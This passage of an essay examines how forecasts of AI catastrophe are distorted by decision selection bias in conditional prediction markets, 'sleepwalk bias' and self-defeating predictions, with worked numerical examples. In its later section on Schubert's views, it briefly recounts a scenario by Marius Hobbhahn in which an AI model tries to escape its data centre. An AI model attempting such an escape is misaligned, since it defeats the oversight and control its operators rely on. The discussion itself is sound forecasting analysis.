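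The Forecasting Research Institute's panel members also reasoned that faster progress leaves policy less time to adapt. Their higher estimates of catastrophe risk under rapid progress could come from thinking society is less likely to respond, from believing that fast progress is dangerous in itself, or from both.

### Markets on the consequences of decisions

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed in 1999 that decision makers could use betting markets to predict what their choices would lead to. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if some event happens, so a price of 30 cents suggests a probability of about 30%. A *conditional* prediction market refunds every bet unless a stated condition comes true. In Hanson's example from his slides *Conditional Markets*, one market estimates the chance of war if the United States moves its troops, another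 estimates the chance if it doesn't, and the government compares the prices. He later coined the word *futarchy* for a government in which voters choose the goals and markets like these choose the policies.

In the two-world model, traders would pay about 26 cents for a contract on catastrophe that counts only if society responds, and about 10 cents for one that counts only if it doesn't. A government that compared the two prices would decide against responding, even though a response would lower the risk from 21.5% to 12.7%. A real market would have to use a milder disaster, because nobody could collect after an extinction.

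Several critics have made this objection with their own examples. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight (2022) imagined a climate treaty that does nothing. If emissions rise, the climate changes in frightening ways and voters demand the treaty, so traders expect higher emissions in the worlds where it becomes law. Dynomight also discussed a real market that ran on internet points. Its traders gave an 18% chance that someone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat in 2022 if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and related prices implied about 5.4% if NATO didn't. Most of the gap probably reflected the danger of NATO and Russian planes clashing, but some of it could have arisen because a declaration would have revealed that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people thought.

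*Prediction Markets are Confounded*, an earlier post by Anders_H, proves the point with seven equally likely states of the world, two of which end in a nuclear attack on the United States. The example assumes that the result of the next presidential election doesn't affect whether the attack happens, so putting either candidate in office would leave the chance at 2/7. But one candidate tends to win when North Korea's leader, who might attack, stays in power. The chance of an attack is therefore 1/3 given that this candidate wins and 1/4 given that the other does. Market prices would favour the second candidate even if everyone agreed that the election had no effect on the attack.

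*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, a critique from January 2026, describes the case most like AI. A government is considering a bailout in case an economic crisis is coming. The bailout would help, but approving it would signal that the crisis is real. Traders therefore expect a worse economy if the bailout is approved, and a government that follows the market prices rejects it. An emergency halt to AI training could be rejected for the same reason. The more credible the halt was as a sign of serious danger, the worse the outcome traders would expect if it were approved.

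Hanson accepts that this problem exists and calls it decision selection bias. His slides already list it as a potential problem. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he gives an example in which traders know only roughly what a company would be worth with and without its chief executive, while the board knows exactly. The prices then favour keeping an executive whom the board should fire. He built this example as a worst case, and says that other versions of it show that the problem is rare. He thinks the two kinds of estimate differ only when the decision rests on information that the market prices don't include. He therefore recommends letting insiders trade, or letting the market make the decision, and announcing clearly when the decision is about to happen.

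The two-world model supports this diagnosis. Society responds more often in hard worlds, so somebody must learn about the difficulty of alignment after the traders set their prices. If traders already knew that alignment was hard, they would price catastrophe at 40 cents with a response and 60 cents without. If they knew it was easy, the prices would be 1 cent and 5 cents. In both cases, someone comparing the two prices would correctly conclude that responding reduces the risk.

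Dynomight argued in June 2025 that putting the market in charge doesn't solve the problem. Suppose coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B always lands the same way, with a 59% chance that it's heads. After a week of trading, someone flips the coin with the higher price and pays $1 per contract if it lands heads. Everyone who bet on the other coin gets a refund. Coin A is the better choice, but traders who expect others to find out which way B lands will pay more for B, because they win if it's heads and get their money back if it's tails and the price collapses.

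Bolton Bailey, a user of the prediction site Manifold, ran this as a real market and revealed the truth about coin B 24 hours before trading closed. Traders quickly pushed coin B to about 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article from the site's newsletter. The article still calls the set-up an artificial edge case, because real decision makers rarely know the exact odds or get a scheduled revelation just before they choose. It also describes a later contest in which Manifold's traders used conditional markets to pick moves in rock-paper-scissors and beat a human opponent 4–3, though its author doesn't consider that a meaningful test.

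Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agrees that the coin prices are badly biased and says this is because new information arrives after traders set a price but before someone decides. He advises avoiding that order. If nobody knows when the decision will come, he would hold a new market just before each possible decision time, with "wait" as one of the options.

This advice is reasonable for a board that meets next week, but people making long-range forecasts of AI risk can't follow it. Someone who estimates in 2026 how likely a catastrophe is by 2100 if governments respond makes that estimate decades before some of the decisions. Governments will learn a great deal in between and will probably act on it. So decision selection bias should be common in this kind of forecast, even if it is rare in company boardrooms. Experts who answer a survey question about the same condition face the same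 problem, even with no money at stake.

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* claims that the bias is common in markets too, even without outside information. If traders come to believe that the market approves bailouts only in bad times, each has a reason to price bad times into the bailout contract, which sustains the belief. Whether real traders would settle on such beliefs is unknown, because hardly anyone has used markets to govern. The post's main real-world evidence comes from Ford, which in the mid-2000s ran internal markets on whether customers would like new car features if Ford tested them. Traders were far too optimistic about the features with low prices, perhaps because they assumed that Ford would only test a feature with some merit. This evidence is weak, though, because Ford may also have cancelled some of those markets instead of settling them at zero.

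### Randomised decisions

A decision made by coin flip gives no information about the danger. In a procedure Dynomight described in 2022, the decision maker rolls a 20-sided die after the market closes. If it lands on 20, the bets count and a coin flip determines the decision. Otherwise, everyone gets a refund and the decision maker does whatever seems best, using the prices as a guide. Since traders win or lose money only when the coin decides, their prices should match the imposed probabilities. In the two-world model, the prices would be 12.7 cents with a response and 21.5 cents without one.

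The refunds are essential. If all the bets counted and a coin decided only 5% of cases, the prices in the model would be 24.8 cents with a response and 10.8 cents without, hardly better than before. The two prices would not come out in the right order until coins decided about 63% of cases. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* shows with a similar calculation that a little randomising has little effect in a market where every bet counts.

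In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson proposes a less harmful version, in which a government randomly rejects about 5% of the changes it was about to make. Skipping a new change usually does less harm than making one nobody wanted. He says this fixes only the estimates for rejected proposals, and one of his readers asked whether the bets would also have to depend on the rejection being random. In the two-world model they would. If the "no response" bets counted only when society was about to respond and was randomly stopped, traders would price them at 39.7 cents, compared with 25.6 cents for bets that counted when the response went ahead. This comparison is fair for a government that already leans towards responding, because both prices cover the same mix of hard and easy worlds.

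Economists and computer scientists have studied a related problem, in which a forecaster can influence a decision by lying. If the decision maker always picks the option with the best forecast, a forecaster can make a good option look bad, and nobody will ever find out that it would have gone well. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that no scoring rule always rewards honesty under this policy. According to *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2014 that honesty is rewarded exactly when the decision maker commits to giving every option some chance of selection and scales up the rewards for forecasts about the unlikely ones. The decision maker can still choose the best-looking option nearly all the time.

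*Replication Markets* (2020) describes an application to scientific studies, in which traders bet on whether other researchers would get the same result if they repeated a study. The organisers can repeat only a few studies, so they might give each one a 5% chance of being repeated and multiply the payoffs by 20 for those they repeat. Choosing at random does almost no harm here, because at worst the organisers check a less interesting study.

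Randomising a response to AI danger would be much harder. As *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out, the decision maker must sometimes take the option with the worse forecast, and no government will decide at random whether to stop a technology it considers deadly. Even Dynomight hoped that NATO wouldn't randomise its decision about a no-fly zone. Smaller measures are more suitable. For example, a government could randomly choose which companies to inspect first, but the prices would then reflect the expected effect of an inspection, which may be a poor guide to the effect of a worldwide halt.

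Traders also have little reason to research a bet that probably won't count. A commenter on *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw*, a post that defends Hanson's idea, suggests running 1,000 markets on different questions and announcing that bets will be refunded in all but one, chosen at random. The stakes in that one market can then be 1,000 times as high.

Larger stakes would also help against manipulation. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* describes a bad contractor who buys up market contracts to make its own bid look good. Only 1% of markets settle, and in the rest the government follows the higher price 80% of the time. Because the contractor usually gets its money back, it could stake about 160 times the value of the government contract and still expect a profit. If bets counted for 100 times as much in the markets that settle, the limit would fall to about 1.6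 times the value of the government contract. That is still a serious weakness if the manipulator is a rich AI company and the honest traders are poor.

### Repairs without a coin

Some repairs avoid random decisions but work only under other conditions. Hanson has suggested election markets that count only if the vote is very close, so that luck effectively picks the winner. Dynomight likes the idea but notes that a close result can have effects of its own, such as riots. Asking about an outcome that comes long after the decision prevents the outcome from causing the decision, but it doesn't remove confounders. For example, a billionaire who hates a company's chief executive might buy the company, fire him and then wreck it out of spite. The firing would then look disastrous even if the executive was incompetent.

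*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* suggests rewarding forecasters for predicting an observable stand-in for each option's consequences, so that their rewards don't depend on which option the decision maker chooses. For AI, the stand-in might be how well a proposed safeguard performs in a test that its organisers will run whatever the government decides. The method works only as well as the test predicts behaviour in a real crisis.

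The most direct fix is to ask about each possible world separately. In the two-world model, this takes four conditional markets, one for each row of the first table, and a fifth on whether alignment is hard. Pearl's second equation then gives the imposed probability. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* suggests this approach but calls it impractical, because the number of markets grows exponentially with the number of confounders and people may disagree about what the confounders are. Ten yes-or-no confounders would require 2,048 conditional markets, nearly all of which would end in refunds. The markets also have to condition on whatever influences both the response and the catastrophe, such as an early accident, but not on effects of the response, such as slower research.

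A prediction market on whether alignment is hard might never pay out, because people could avoid a catastrophe without learning whether they had been skilful or lucky. Experts in a survey can still give their probabilities for each world, since nobody has to settle a bet. Readers could then use these probabilities to calculate all five figures in the second table.

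## Sleepwalk bias: the claim that forecasters underrate human reaction

To combine probabilities for separate possible worlds into one overall figure, a forecaster has to estimate how likely people are to respond in each. In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, the philosopher Stefan Schubert (2016) argued that people who predict disasters usually underestimate how much others will do to avoid a disaster they can see coming. He called this tendency *sleepwalk bias*. Schubert published the essay on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with people who worry about AI, and much of the argument for and against it is in the comments.

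How far the bias distorts a forecast depends on how much a response would help. Take the hypothetical forecaster who puts catastrophe at 20% without a response and 2% with one. If the right probability of a response is 70%, her overall estimate should be 7.4%. If she thinks it is only 40%, she will report 12.8%. More generally, let a be the risk without a response, b the risk with one, r the right probability of a response and q the probability she uses. If a response is equally likely whatever the danger, her estimate is too high by

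(r − q) × (a − b)

If a pessimist thinks a response would only cut the risk from 98% to 95%, underestimating the chance of a response by just as much would add less than one percentage point to their estimate. So underestimating how often people react can't explain the very highest estimates, unless those forecasters also underestimate how much a reaction would help.

### The argument

Schubert's reasoning has four steps:

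1. When a disaster is in view, people often work hard and cleverly enough to prevent it.
2. Forecasters tend to extend current trends and leave out much of that work.
3. Forecasts of disaster are therefore too pessimistic on average.
4. People who study existential risk probably share the fault, since it seems to be a common one.

His examples are Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to prevent a bloody revolution, predictions of environmental disaster and resource shortage, and the Y2K computer bug. He thinks most or all of these cases could have ended in catastrophe if people had not acted.

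He gives two causes. One is that reasoning about reactions is hard. Extending a trend is easy, but predicting a reaction requires many guesses about who will notice the problem, what they will try and whether it will work. A forecaster who gives up and just extends the trend implicitly assigns zero probability to a response.

The other cause is a confusion between predictions and warnings. Schubert defines a prediction as what the forecaster would bet on, all things considered, and a warning as what she thinks will happen unless people take appropriate action. A warning is therefore close to a business-as-usual estimate, and it can be accurate even if the disaster never comes. Schubert accepts that some famous failed predictions may have been warnings, and so weren't as bad as they look. But he thinks people switch between the two without noticing, and that the resulting estimates are too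 pessimistic if read as predictions. Some may also prefer to make predictions because they alarm people more than warnings do.

These causes need different remedies. A forecaster who has mixed up two questions will do better if she is asked one of them clearly. Clear wording won't do much for a forecaster who can't imagine how governments would react. And if a newspaper printed a forecaster's accurate warning as a prediction, only the newspaper's readers are too pessimistic.

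### A tendency in forecasts, not a law of history

Schubert called sleepwalk bias a *pro tanto* reason to be somewhat less worried about existential risk, meaning a reason that other reasons can outweigh. He did not claim that people always avert disasters, and he allowed that stronger considerations on the other side might mean forecasters are too optimistic overall.

One of Schubert's readers mentioned the "Law of Slow Moving Disasters" proposed by Scott Adams, the cartoonist who drew *Dilbert*, which says that humanity always finds a way to avoid a slow disaster it can see coming. Adams's examples were the food shortage Malthus predicted, nuclear war, the exhaustion of oil supplies and the collapse of the American economy under its debts, none of which had happened. Another reader pointed out that Adams's evidence on debt was a shrinking deficit, which still adds to the debt. Schubert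 replied that Adams's law describes what happens to the world, whereas sleepwalk bias describes which way forecasts err. If people act in 60% of cases and forecasters expect them to act in 40%, forecasters have sleepwalk bias even though people sleepwalk in four cases out of ten.

A single clear counterexample would refute Adams's law, and smoking is a good candidate. Researchers had shown by the 1950s that smoking kills, yet the worldwide death toll was still climbing half a century later. A defender of the law could point out that smoking death rates eventually fell in rich countries, and ask how fast a response must be, and whose it must be, to count. Those are fair questions, but the law offers little comfort if it holds only when we count responses that take decades or occur only in some countries.

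Adams may also be wrong to find slowness reassuring. *Slow Threats and Environmental Policy* (Olson and Rejeski, 2018) describes environmental problems in which small changes, hardly noticeable one at a time, add up to large effects. Unlike abrupt dangers such as oil spills, these problems don't demand an immediate response. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, adds that political appointees in the US government stay for two years on average, so they tend to give low priority to problems that take decades. If Adams answered that his law covers only disasters people can see coming, no evidence could disprove it, because any disaster people failed to prevent could be excused as one they hadn't properly seen.

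### Objections

The most obvious complaint is that Schubert drew his examples from disasters that didn't happen. One commenter said that testing for the bias would require collecting a representative sample of predictions and checking how they turned out, and that he could think of cases on both sides. Another listed examples of what he called "anti-sleepwalk bias". The crisis before the First World War lasted more than a month, yet diplomats failed to prevent the war. The *Titanic* took over two and a half hours to sink, but the crew did not fill the lifeboats. Before 2008, traders took reckless risks because they assumed the monetary authorities had the economy under control.

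Schubert replied that he never denied that people sleepwalk into disasters, so examples of it are not evidence against his claim. A counterexample would need someone who predicted that people would act and was wrong. This reply works well against a bare list of catastrophes, but less well against the commenter's cases, because the commenter described each as one in which everyone assumed that someone would do something. If traders before 2008 did rely on the authorities to act, they overestimated the response. But neither side cited an actual forecast from 1914 or 2008, so the exchange did not settle the question.

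The same selection problem affects a more sweeping argument. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming as technological dooms that people expected but that haven't destroyed civilisation, and mentions AI as the latest. It does say that each prediction should be judged on its own reasoning. But if a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be left to list it, so we would see only failures however good the forecasters were. A failed prediction also doesn't show that the forecaster underrated human reaction. She may have believed in a danger that never existed, which is a different mistake and would need a different correction.

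Disasters can also be avoided by luck. One commenter objected to Adams's use of the Cold War as a case of people seeing a disaster coming and finding a way to avoid it. In the commenter's account, there were several very close brushes with a nuclear launch before the Soviet Union peacefully fell apart, to everyone's surprise. If he is right, someone who gave nuclear war a 30% chance in 1960 may have judged both the danger and the reaction correctly. But luck and action are hard to separate here, because treaties and hotlines may have reduced how much luck was needed.

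Malthus's work raises doubts about the claim that forecasters leave out human reactions. He is the standard example of a failed prophet, but he said that population would outrun the food supply if it grew without limit, and he described what could limit it. Hunger, disease and war raise the death rate, while late marriage and celibacy lower the birth rate. His forecast therefore included a human response, but he expected far too little from better farming, the reaction that Adams credits with saving us. Whether he had sleepwalk bias seems to depend on which response we consider.

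Schubert himself raised the main doubt about his last step, which extends the claim from forecasters in general to people who study existential risk. He wrote that these people have thought a great deal about the subject and may have overcome the bias or even overcorrected for it, but he had no evidence either way. The question has since become one of those that divide people who discuss AI risk. A commenter on *Three camps in AI x-risk discussions* (x-risk is short for existential risk) described some as believing in "civilizational inadequacy", the idea that society's institutions can't be relied on even for important tasks, and others as regarding that belief as a product of sleepwalk bias. Each side can explain the other's view as a mistake, which suggests that data is needed to settle the question.

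Other biases could have the opposite effect, making forecasters underrate the danger, and could also stop people from responding to it. The New Republic's *Worst-Case Scenarios* describes how unrealistic optimism, judging dangers by how easily examples come to mind, and not wanting to think about unpleasant things can together make people complacent, and how complacency spreads within a group. In *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk*, AI safety researcher Andrew Critch lists biases that he expects to impair judgements of AI risk, including optimism bias and the illusion of control. He says he chose ones that had held up when psychologists repeated the experiments, which gives them better support than sleepwalk bias has.

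On the other hand, Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, argue that people often overreact to frightening risks because fear makes them neglect how unlikely those risks are. This supports Schubert's premise that people act, at least when a danger is frightening enough. But it leaves open whether forecasters anticipate the reaction, and even a strong reaction may not be useful.

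A last worry is that even if the bias is real, correcting for it could do harm. Schubert thought it would be dangerous to cut back efforts against existential risk because of his argument, since so much is at stake and so few people work on the problem. If pessimistic predictions can turn out wrong because they prompt people to act, optimistic ones can also turn out wrong by discouraging action.

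### When people are likelier to sleepwalk

In response to the comments, Schubert added a list of circumstances in which he would expect people to fail to act:

- The catastrophe arrives too fast for anyone to react.
- It is unclear whether it will happen at all, or the people who could act can't easily observe it. He gives the financial crisis as an example, and possibly artificial general intelligence.
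- People can see it, but it isn't vivid enough, especially to voters, to displace more immediate concerns. Climate change is his example.
- The parties are in conflict, as in 1914, or each hopes that the others will bear the cost, as with climate change.
- The problem turns out to be technically harder than people first thought.

He also guessed that forecasters don't distinguish enough between cases where sleepwalking is likely and those where it isn't. Suppose that people fail to act on 10% of slow, obvious dangers and 70% of fast, obscure ones, and that a forecaster expects them to fail half the time with both kinds. She is too pessimistic about the obvious dangers and too optimistic about the obscure ones. If four in five dangers are obvious, people fail to act on 22% overall, so she shows sleepwalk bias on average. But if she corrects for this by lowering her estimate to 22% for both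 kinds, her forecasts for obscure dangers will be much worse than before.

This makes it risky to apply a general discount to estimates of AI catastrophe. AI might be a fast and obscure danger, and the race between technology companies that Ord described looks like the conflicts on Schubert's list. Schubert sensibly concluded that forecasters should work out how much sleepwalking to expect for each existential risk separately.

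### Schubert's later view

In later comments, Schubert has called the bias fairly common in speculation about future disasters and said that people ought to be able to correct for it. He also sees an element of it in the debate about AI risk. His main example is a story about the coming decades by the AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn, in which an AI-designed virus kills about 1,000 people, an AI model tries to escape from its data centre, and the public forgets such incidents as quickly as an oil spill. Schubert replied that people understand oil spills and don't take one as a sign of many more to come, whereas these harms would come from a new and poorly understood technology that was growing more powerful every year. Matthew Barnett quoted this reply with approval in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023), which argues more broadly that governments will regulate AI.

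Schubert also thought that Hobbhahn overrated the power of economic incentives relative to governments and too readily assumed that governments would respond in the wrong way. He found it notable that Hobbhahn was more pessimistic than he was both about how much the public would worry and about what governments could do, since the two questions have little to do with each other. Sleepwalk bias in Hobbhahn would produce this pattern, but so would a bias towards optimism in Schubert.

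In *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, a blogger who builds on Schubert's essay attributes part of the wide spread in estimates of AI risk to unstated assumptions about society's response. This is plausible, but only if some forecasters expect a much weaker response than others do. A bias that everyone shared equally would raise all the estimates without necessarily spreading them out.

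### What would show the bias

Counting the predicted disasters that happened isn't enough to test whether forecasters underrate human reaction. If 100 forecasts each gave a 40% chance of a serious response, a 10% chance of disaster with that response and a 50% chance without it, the expected number of disasters would be 34. The table compares that with two invented sets of outcomes.

| | Forecast | Record A | Record B |
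|---|---|---|---|
| Serious responses | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Disasters despite a response | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| Disasters without a response | 30 | 10 | 15 |
| All disasters | 34 | 18 | 18 |

In both records, the forecasters predicted nearly twice as many disasters as occurred. In record A, they correctly estimated the danger with and without a response, but people responded twice as often as the forecasters expected, which is sleepwalk bias. In record B, they correctly estimated how often people would respond but misjudged the danger. The bottom row alone isn't enough to distinguish these records, but it is all that most lists of failed predictions provide.

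A proper test would therefore need a representative set of forecasts in which people predicted the danger and the response separately. Researchers would have to choose the forecasts without looking at how they turned out, for example by taking every prediction of disaster in certain publications over certain years. They would also have to exclude conditional warnings and decide in advance what counts as a response, including who must do what and by when. Most old forecasts would not qualify because they don't include a probability of a response.

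Predictions of a response are easier to score than predictions of the danger. Researchers can check whether a government passed a law by a given date, but if it did, they can't observe what would have happened without the law. Schubert's central claim is about the response. If people act clearly more often, or more forcefully, than forecasters predicted across a fair sample of dangers, that would be good evidence for the bias, even if nobody agreed on how bad each danger had been. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has made one forecast of this kind, the 50% chance of a government restriction on the release of an AI system by 2030, but a single forecast can't reveal a bias.

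Nobody seems to have published a test like this, or an experiment on sleepwalk bias itself. A simple experiment would randomly ask some forecasters for a single probability of disaster and others for the separate probabilities that make it up. If the second group's combined probabilities were lower, people who give a single number are probably leaving out some of the reaction they would expect if they thought about it. The researchers should try several wordings, since Schubert himself suspects that answers about AI risk depend heavily on how the question is framed. Even a large difference between the groups would not show whether the second group expected enough reaction. Researchers could check that only against a record of what people went on to do.

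## Predictions that change the outcome they predict

A forecaster who keeps Schubert's warnings and predictions separate still has a problem, because publishing either can change how people behave. The hypothetical forecaster is giving a warning when she says that catastrophe is 20% likely if society doesn't respond, and making a prediction when she says that it is 7.4% likely overall.

A warning that frightens a government into acting can still have been right, but predictions are more exposed. Suppose a forecaster puts the overall risk at 20%, a newspaper prints her figure, and an alarmed government cuts the risk to 5%. Her prediction is now four times too high, even if her only mistake was to overlook the effect of publishing it. Had she published 5% instead, the government might have done nothing, and 5% would have been too low. (Epidemic projections that persuade people to stay at home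 can go wrong in the same way.)

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the worry that predictions can change outcomes to the economist Oskar Morgenstern. In 1928 he argued that any economic forecast published with enough authority would alter the economy it described. He concluded that economic theory and statistics alone could never make such forecasting work.

### The fixed-point answer

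Two papers from 1954 showed that a public prediction can still come true after people react to it, if the forecaster picks a number that already allows for their reaction. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) studied prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, while Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the likely winner or towards the underdog.

Let s be the published risk and R(s) the true risk once people have reacted to s. The published number is accurate if R(s) = s, and a number with this property is called a *fixed point*. Suppose the risk is 30% if nobody publishes anything, and publishing s changes it to

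R(s) = 0.30 − 0.25s

Setting s = 0.30 − 0.25s gives 1.25s = 0.30, so s = 0.24. If the forecaster publishes 24%, people do just enough to bring the risk down from 30% to 24%. She could also find this number by trial and error. Publishing 30% would lead to a risk of 22.5%, and publishing 22.5% would lead to a risk of 24.4%. Each further try brings her closer to 24%.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the general proof with a pencil and a square. The published number runs along the bottom from 0 to 1, the true risk R runs up the side, and a diagonal marks the points where the two are equal. Any line drawn from the left edge to the right edge without lifting the pencil or leaving the square has to touch the diagonal. So an accurate number exists whenever R is *continuous*, meaning that the true risk never jumps when the published number changes slightly.

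If more alarming forecasts always lower the risk, at most one forecast can be accurate once published, because any higher forecast would make the actual risk lower and any lower forecast would make it higher. But alarm can also increase the risk, and then more than one forecast can be accurate. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper that publishes the chance of a bank run. Readers who see a high number withdraw their money, and in the example 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate once published. *Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a worldwide prediction platform, raises a similar concern that forecasts of disaster might cause panic or convince people that effort is pointless.

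How people react to a prediction depends partly on what they expect from one another. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) calls people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do "hermits" and those who do the same "trackers". A donor who funds AI safety because she thinks everyone else is neglecting it is a hermit. A company that will slow down only if it expects its rivals to slow down is a tracker, and a forecast that the race will continue gives it a reason to keep racing.

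### When no number is accurate

The 1954 argument fails if the reaction jumps at a threshold. Suppose governments do nothing until the published risk reaches 20%, then cut the true risk from 30% to 5%. No published number can then be accurate. Any number below 20% is too low because the risk stays at 30%, and any number from 20% upwards is too high because the risk falls to 5%. In the drawing, the line breaks off at 20% and the diagonal passes through the gap.

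Critics have doubted that real reactions are smooth enough for the theorem to apply. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites Henshel's 1995 work for the view that continuous reactions are socially unrealistic and that the theorem therefore rarely applies. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) objects that Simon needed to prove a claim about society, which no mathematical theorem could do. This objection seems right for AI. A legislature either passes a law or doesn't, which suggests that reactions jump, but many governments and companies with different thresholds could together produce a fairly smooth reaction. Only evidence about how they behave can settle which description is closer to the truth.

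Forecasters seldom know exactly where a threshold lies, and this ignorance can restore a solution. Oesterheld and colleagues note that an expert can average over anything she is unsure of, which leaves a risk that depends only on what she publishes. Suppose she thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 10% and 30%. If she publishes a number s in that range, she gives governments a chance of (s − 0.10)/0.20 of acting, so her estimate of the risk is

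R(s) = 0.30 − 0.25 × (s − 0.10)/0.20

This equals s when s is about 18.9%. If she publishes that figure, she thinks governments have a 44% chance of acting, so the weighted average of 5% (if they act) and 30% (if they don't) is 18.9%.

The figure is accurate only in the sense that it matches her beliefs. Once she sees whether governments act, she will want to replace 18.9% with 5% if they do or 30% if they don't. She can't find 18.9% by trial and error. If she tries 18%, she gets a risk of 20%, and if she then tries 20%, she gets 17.5%. The swings widen until she is alternating between 5% and 30%. She has to solve the equation, which requires knowing how governments react. If she is nearly sure of the threshold and places it between 19% and 21%, the solution is 19.8%, but publishing a figure one point higher would lower the risk by 12.5 points.

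Palacio-Vera makes the related criticism that the 1954 papers require the forecaster to know the whole reaction in advance, including how far people will believe her. In the smooth example, if people reacted only half as strongly as she expected, publishing 24% would leave the risk at 27%, and the accurate forecast would have been 26.7%. An error of three points hardly matters in estimates of AI catastrophe, where experts differ by tens of points, but a similar misjudgement could matter a great deal near a threshold.

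A forecaster can also deal with jumps in the reaction by randomising. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that forecasts chosen partly at random can still match outcomes on average. In the threshold example, a forecaster who faced many such dangers could publish 20% for a randomly chosen 40% of them and 19.9% for the rest. Governments would act on the first group and ignore the second, and disasters would follow in 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 30%, or 20%, of cases. Her forecasts would be accurate on average over the long run, but each would be at least ten points out, and a government reading one could not tell whether its own risk was 5% or 30%. Perdomo also shows that forecasts can match outcomes on average while explaining none of the variation in them.

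### Publishing conditional forecasts instead

In the threshold example, the forecaster could avoid the problem by publishing two numbers, 30% if governments do nothing and 5% if they act. Publishing them may change what governments do, but both numbers stay accurate. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends this approach for AI and other disasters because it lets an expert give a warning as well as an accurate forecast that accounts for countermeasures. *Save 2050* similarly proposes wording forecasts as "if no action is taken, then ..." and showing several scenarios side by side.

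The blogger who made the first proposal thinks it would also help climate scientists, who he says often sound more alarmed in the popular media than in their papers. He attributes this to a fear that a prediction accounting for society's efforts would reduce the worry that motivates those efforts. He doesn't test this explanation, and journalists could produce the same pattern by choosing the more alarming quotations. But a scientist who does have this fear could publish both figures and wouldn't have to choose between frightening people and being accurate.

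Conditional forecasts work only if publishing them affects the risk only through the response they mention. If the 30% figure also made AI companies more careful, the risk without government action would fall below 30%. The two forecasts also leave out how likely governments are to act, which an overall estimate requires. Adding that probability can bring the original problem back, since campaigners who read that governments are 90% likely to act may stop campaigning, making action less likely.

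In practice, readers may quote only the alarming half. A headline that says "30% chance of AI catastrophe" turns the conditional warning back into a plain prediction, and in the example it would push governments past their threshold and make the prediction wrong. A company lobbying against regulation could instead quote only the 5%. Summaries do drop conditions, as the online collection did when it filed Yudkowsky's view under "almost certain". Publishing both numbers is still better than publishing one, because a reader who doubts the headline can look up the condition, which is impossible if the forecaster never stated it.

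### How much one answer matters

The 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey had 1,580 respondents. If one of them had answered 100% instead of 10%, the mean would have risen by less than 0.06 percentage points. With the survey's mean as the published number, that rise would have lowered the true risk by about 0.014 points under the smooth reaction above. The median would have moved even less, if at all. A respondent can therefore ignore the effect of her own answer on the risk.

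The published result of the whole survey could have a larger effect. If every respondent had privately put the risk at 30% and ignored the effect of publication, the survey would have reported 30% when the true risk was 22.5%. This assumes that people react strongly to a single number. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* acknowledges that most predictions have less influence than this, partly because decision makers may know that a forecast already counts on their efforts. The footballer Mohamed Salah, for example, doesn't stop trying to score when forecasts favour Liverpool. Governments also learn about AI from accidents, lobbyists and their own advisers, so a survey is at most one influence among many.

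If publishing a figure ten points higher lowered the true risk by one point, a forecaster who ignored this effect would report 30% when the risk was 27%. This three-point error is much smaller than the difference between her estimates with and without a societal response, which can be tens of points. For most surveys, whether respondents assumed any response therefore matters more than whether they allowed for the effect of the survey itself. The exception would be a forecast with official standing. A law that halted large training runs whenever an expert panel's estimate reached 20% would create the kind of jump in risk that leaves the panel with no accurate number to publish.

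### Exaggerating for effect

The most accurate forecast is rarely the one that does the most good. In the smooth example, publishing 100% would bring the risk down to 5%, so a forecaster who cared more about preventing the catastrophe than about being right might be tempted to exaggerate. She probably couldn't do it often. *Save 2050* warns that people soon stop trusting forecasts that keep failing, and as they lost trust, they would react less.

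Rewarding forecasters for accuracy doesn't remove the temptation. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who can't influence the event gets the best expected score by reporting what she believes. But if her forecast influences the event as in the smooth example, her best report is about 28.3%, although the risk would then be only 22.9%. Overstating the danger improves her expected score because it makes the catastrophe less likely, and outcomes are easier to predict when one of them is very likely.

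Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the report with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point. Errors of more than 5–10% were common in their simulations. For yes-or-no questions, they can design scoring rules that bring the best report arbitrarily close to a fixed point, provided there is a limit on how strongly the forecast influences the outcome. They also show that no scoring rule can do this for questions with more than two possible outcomes.

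Central banking offers some evidence that experts shade their forecasts. Both voting and non-voting members of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates, submit inflation forecasts. Tillmann (2011), in *Strategic forecasting on the FOMC*, found that non-voters who wanted tighter policy systematically forecast more inflation than the consensus, and that those who wanted looser policy forecast less. He interprets this as an attempt by non-voters to influence the debate.

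The pattern could also arise from sincere forecasts, because someone who expects high inflation has good reason to want higher interest rates. *Appropriate Monetary Policy and Forecast Disagreement at the FOMC* (Schultefrankenfeld, 2017) found that members who voted for a higher rate than the majority also forecast higher inflation. Those members had less need to argue through their forecasts because they could vote, so some of the pattern among non-voters is probably sincere too.

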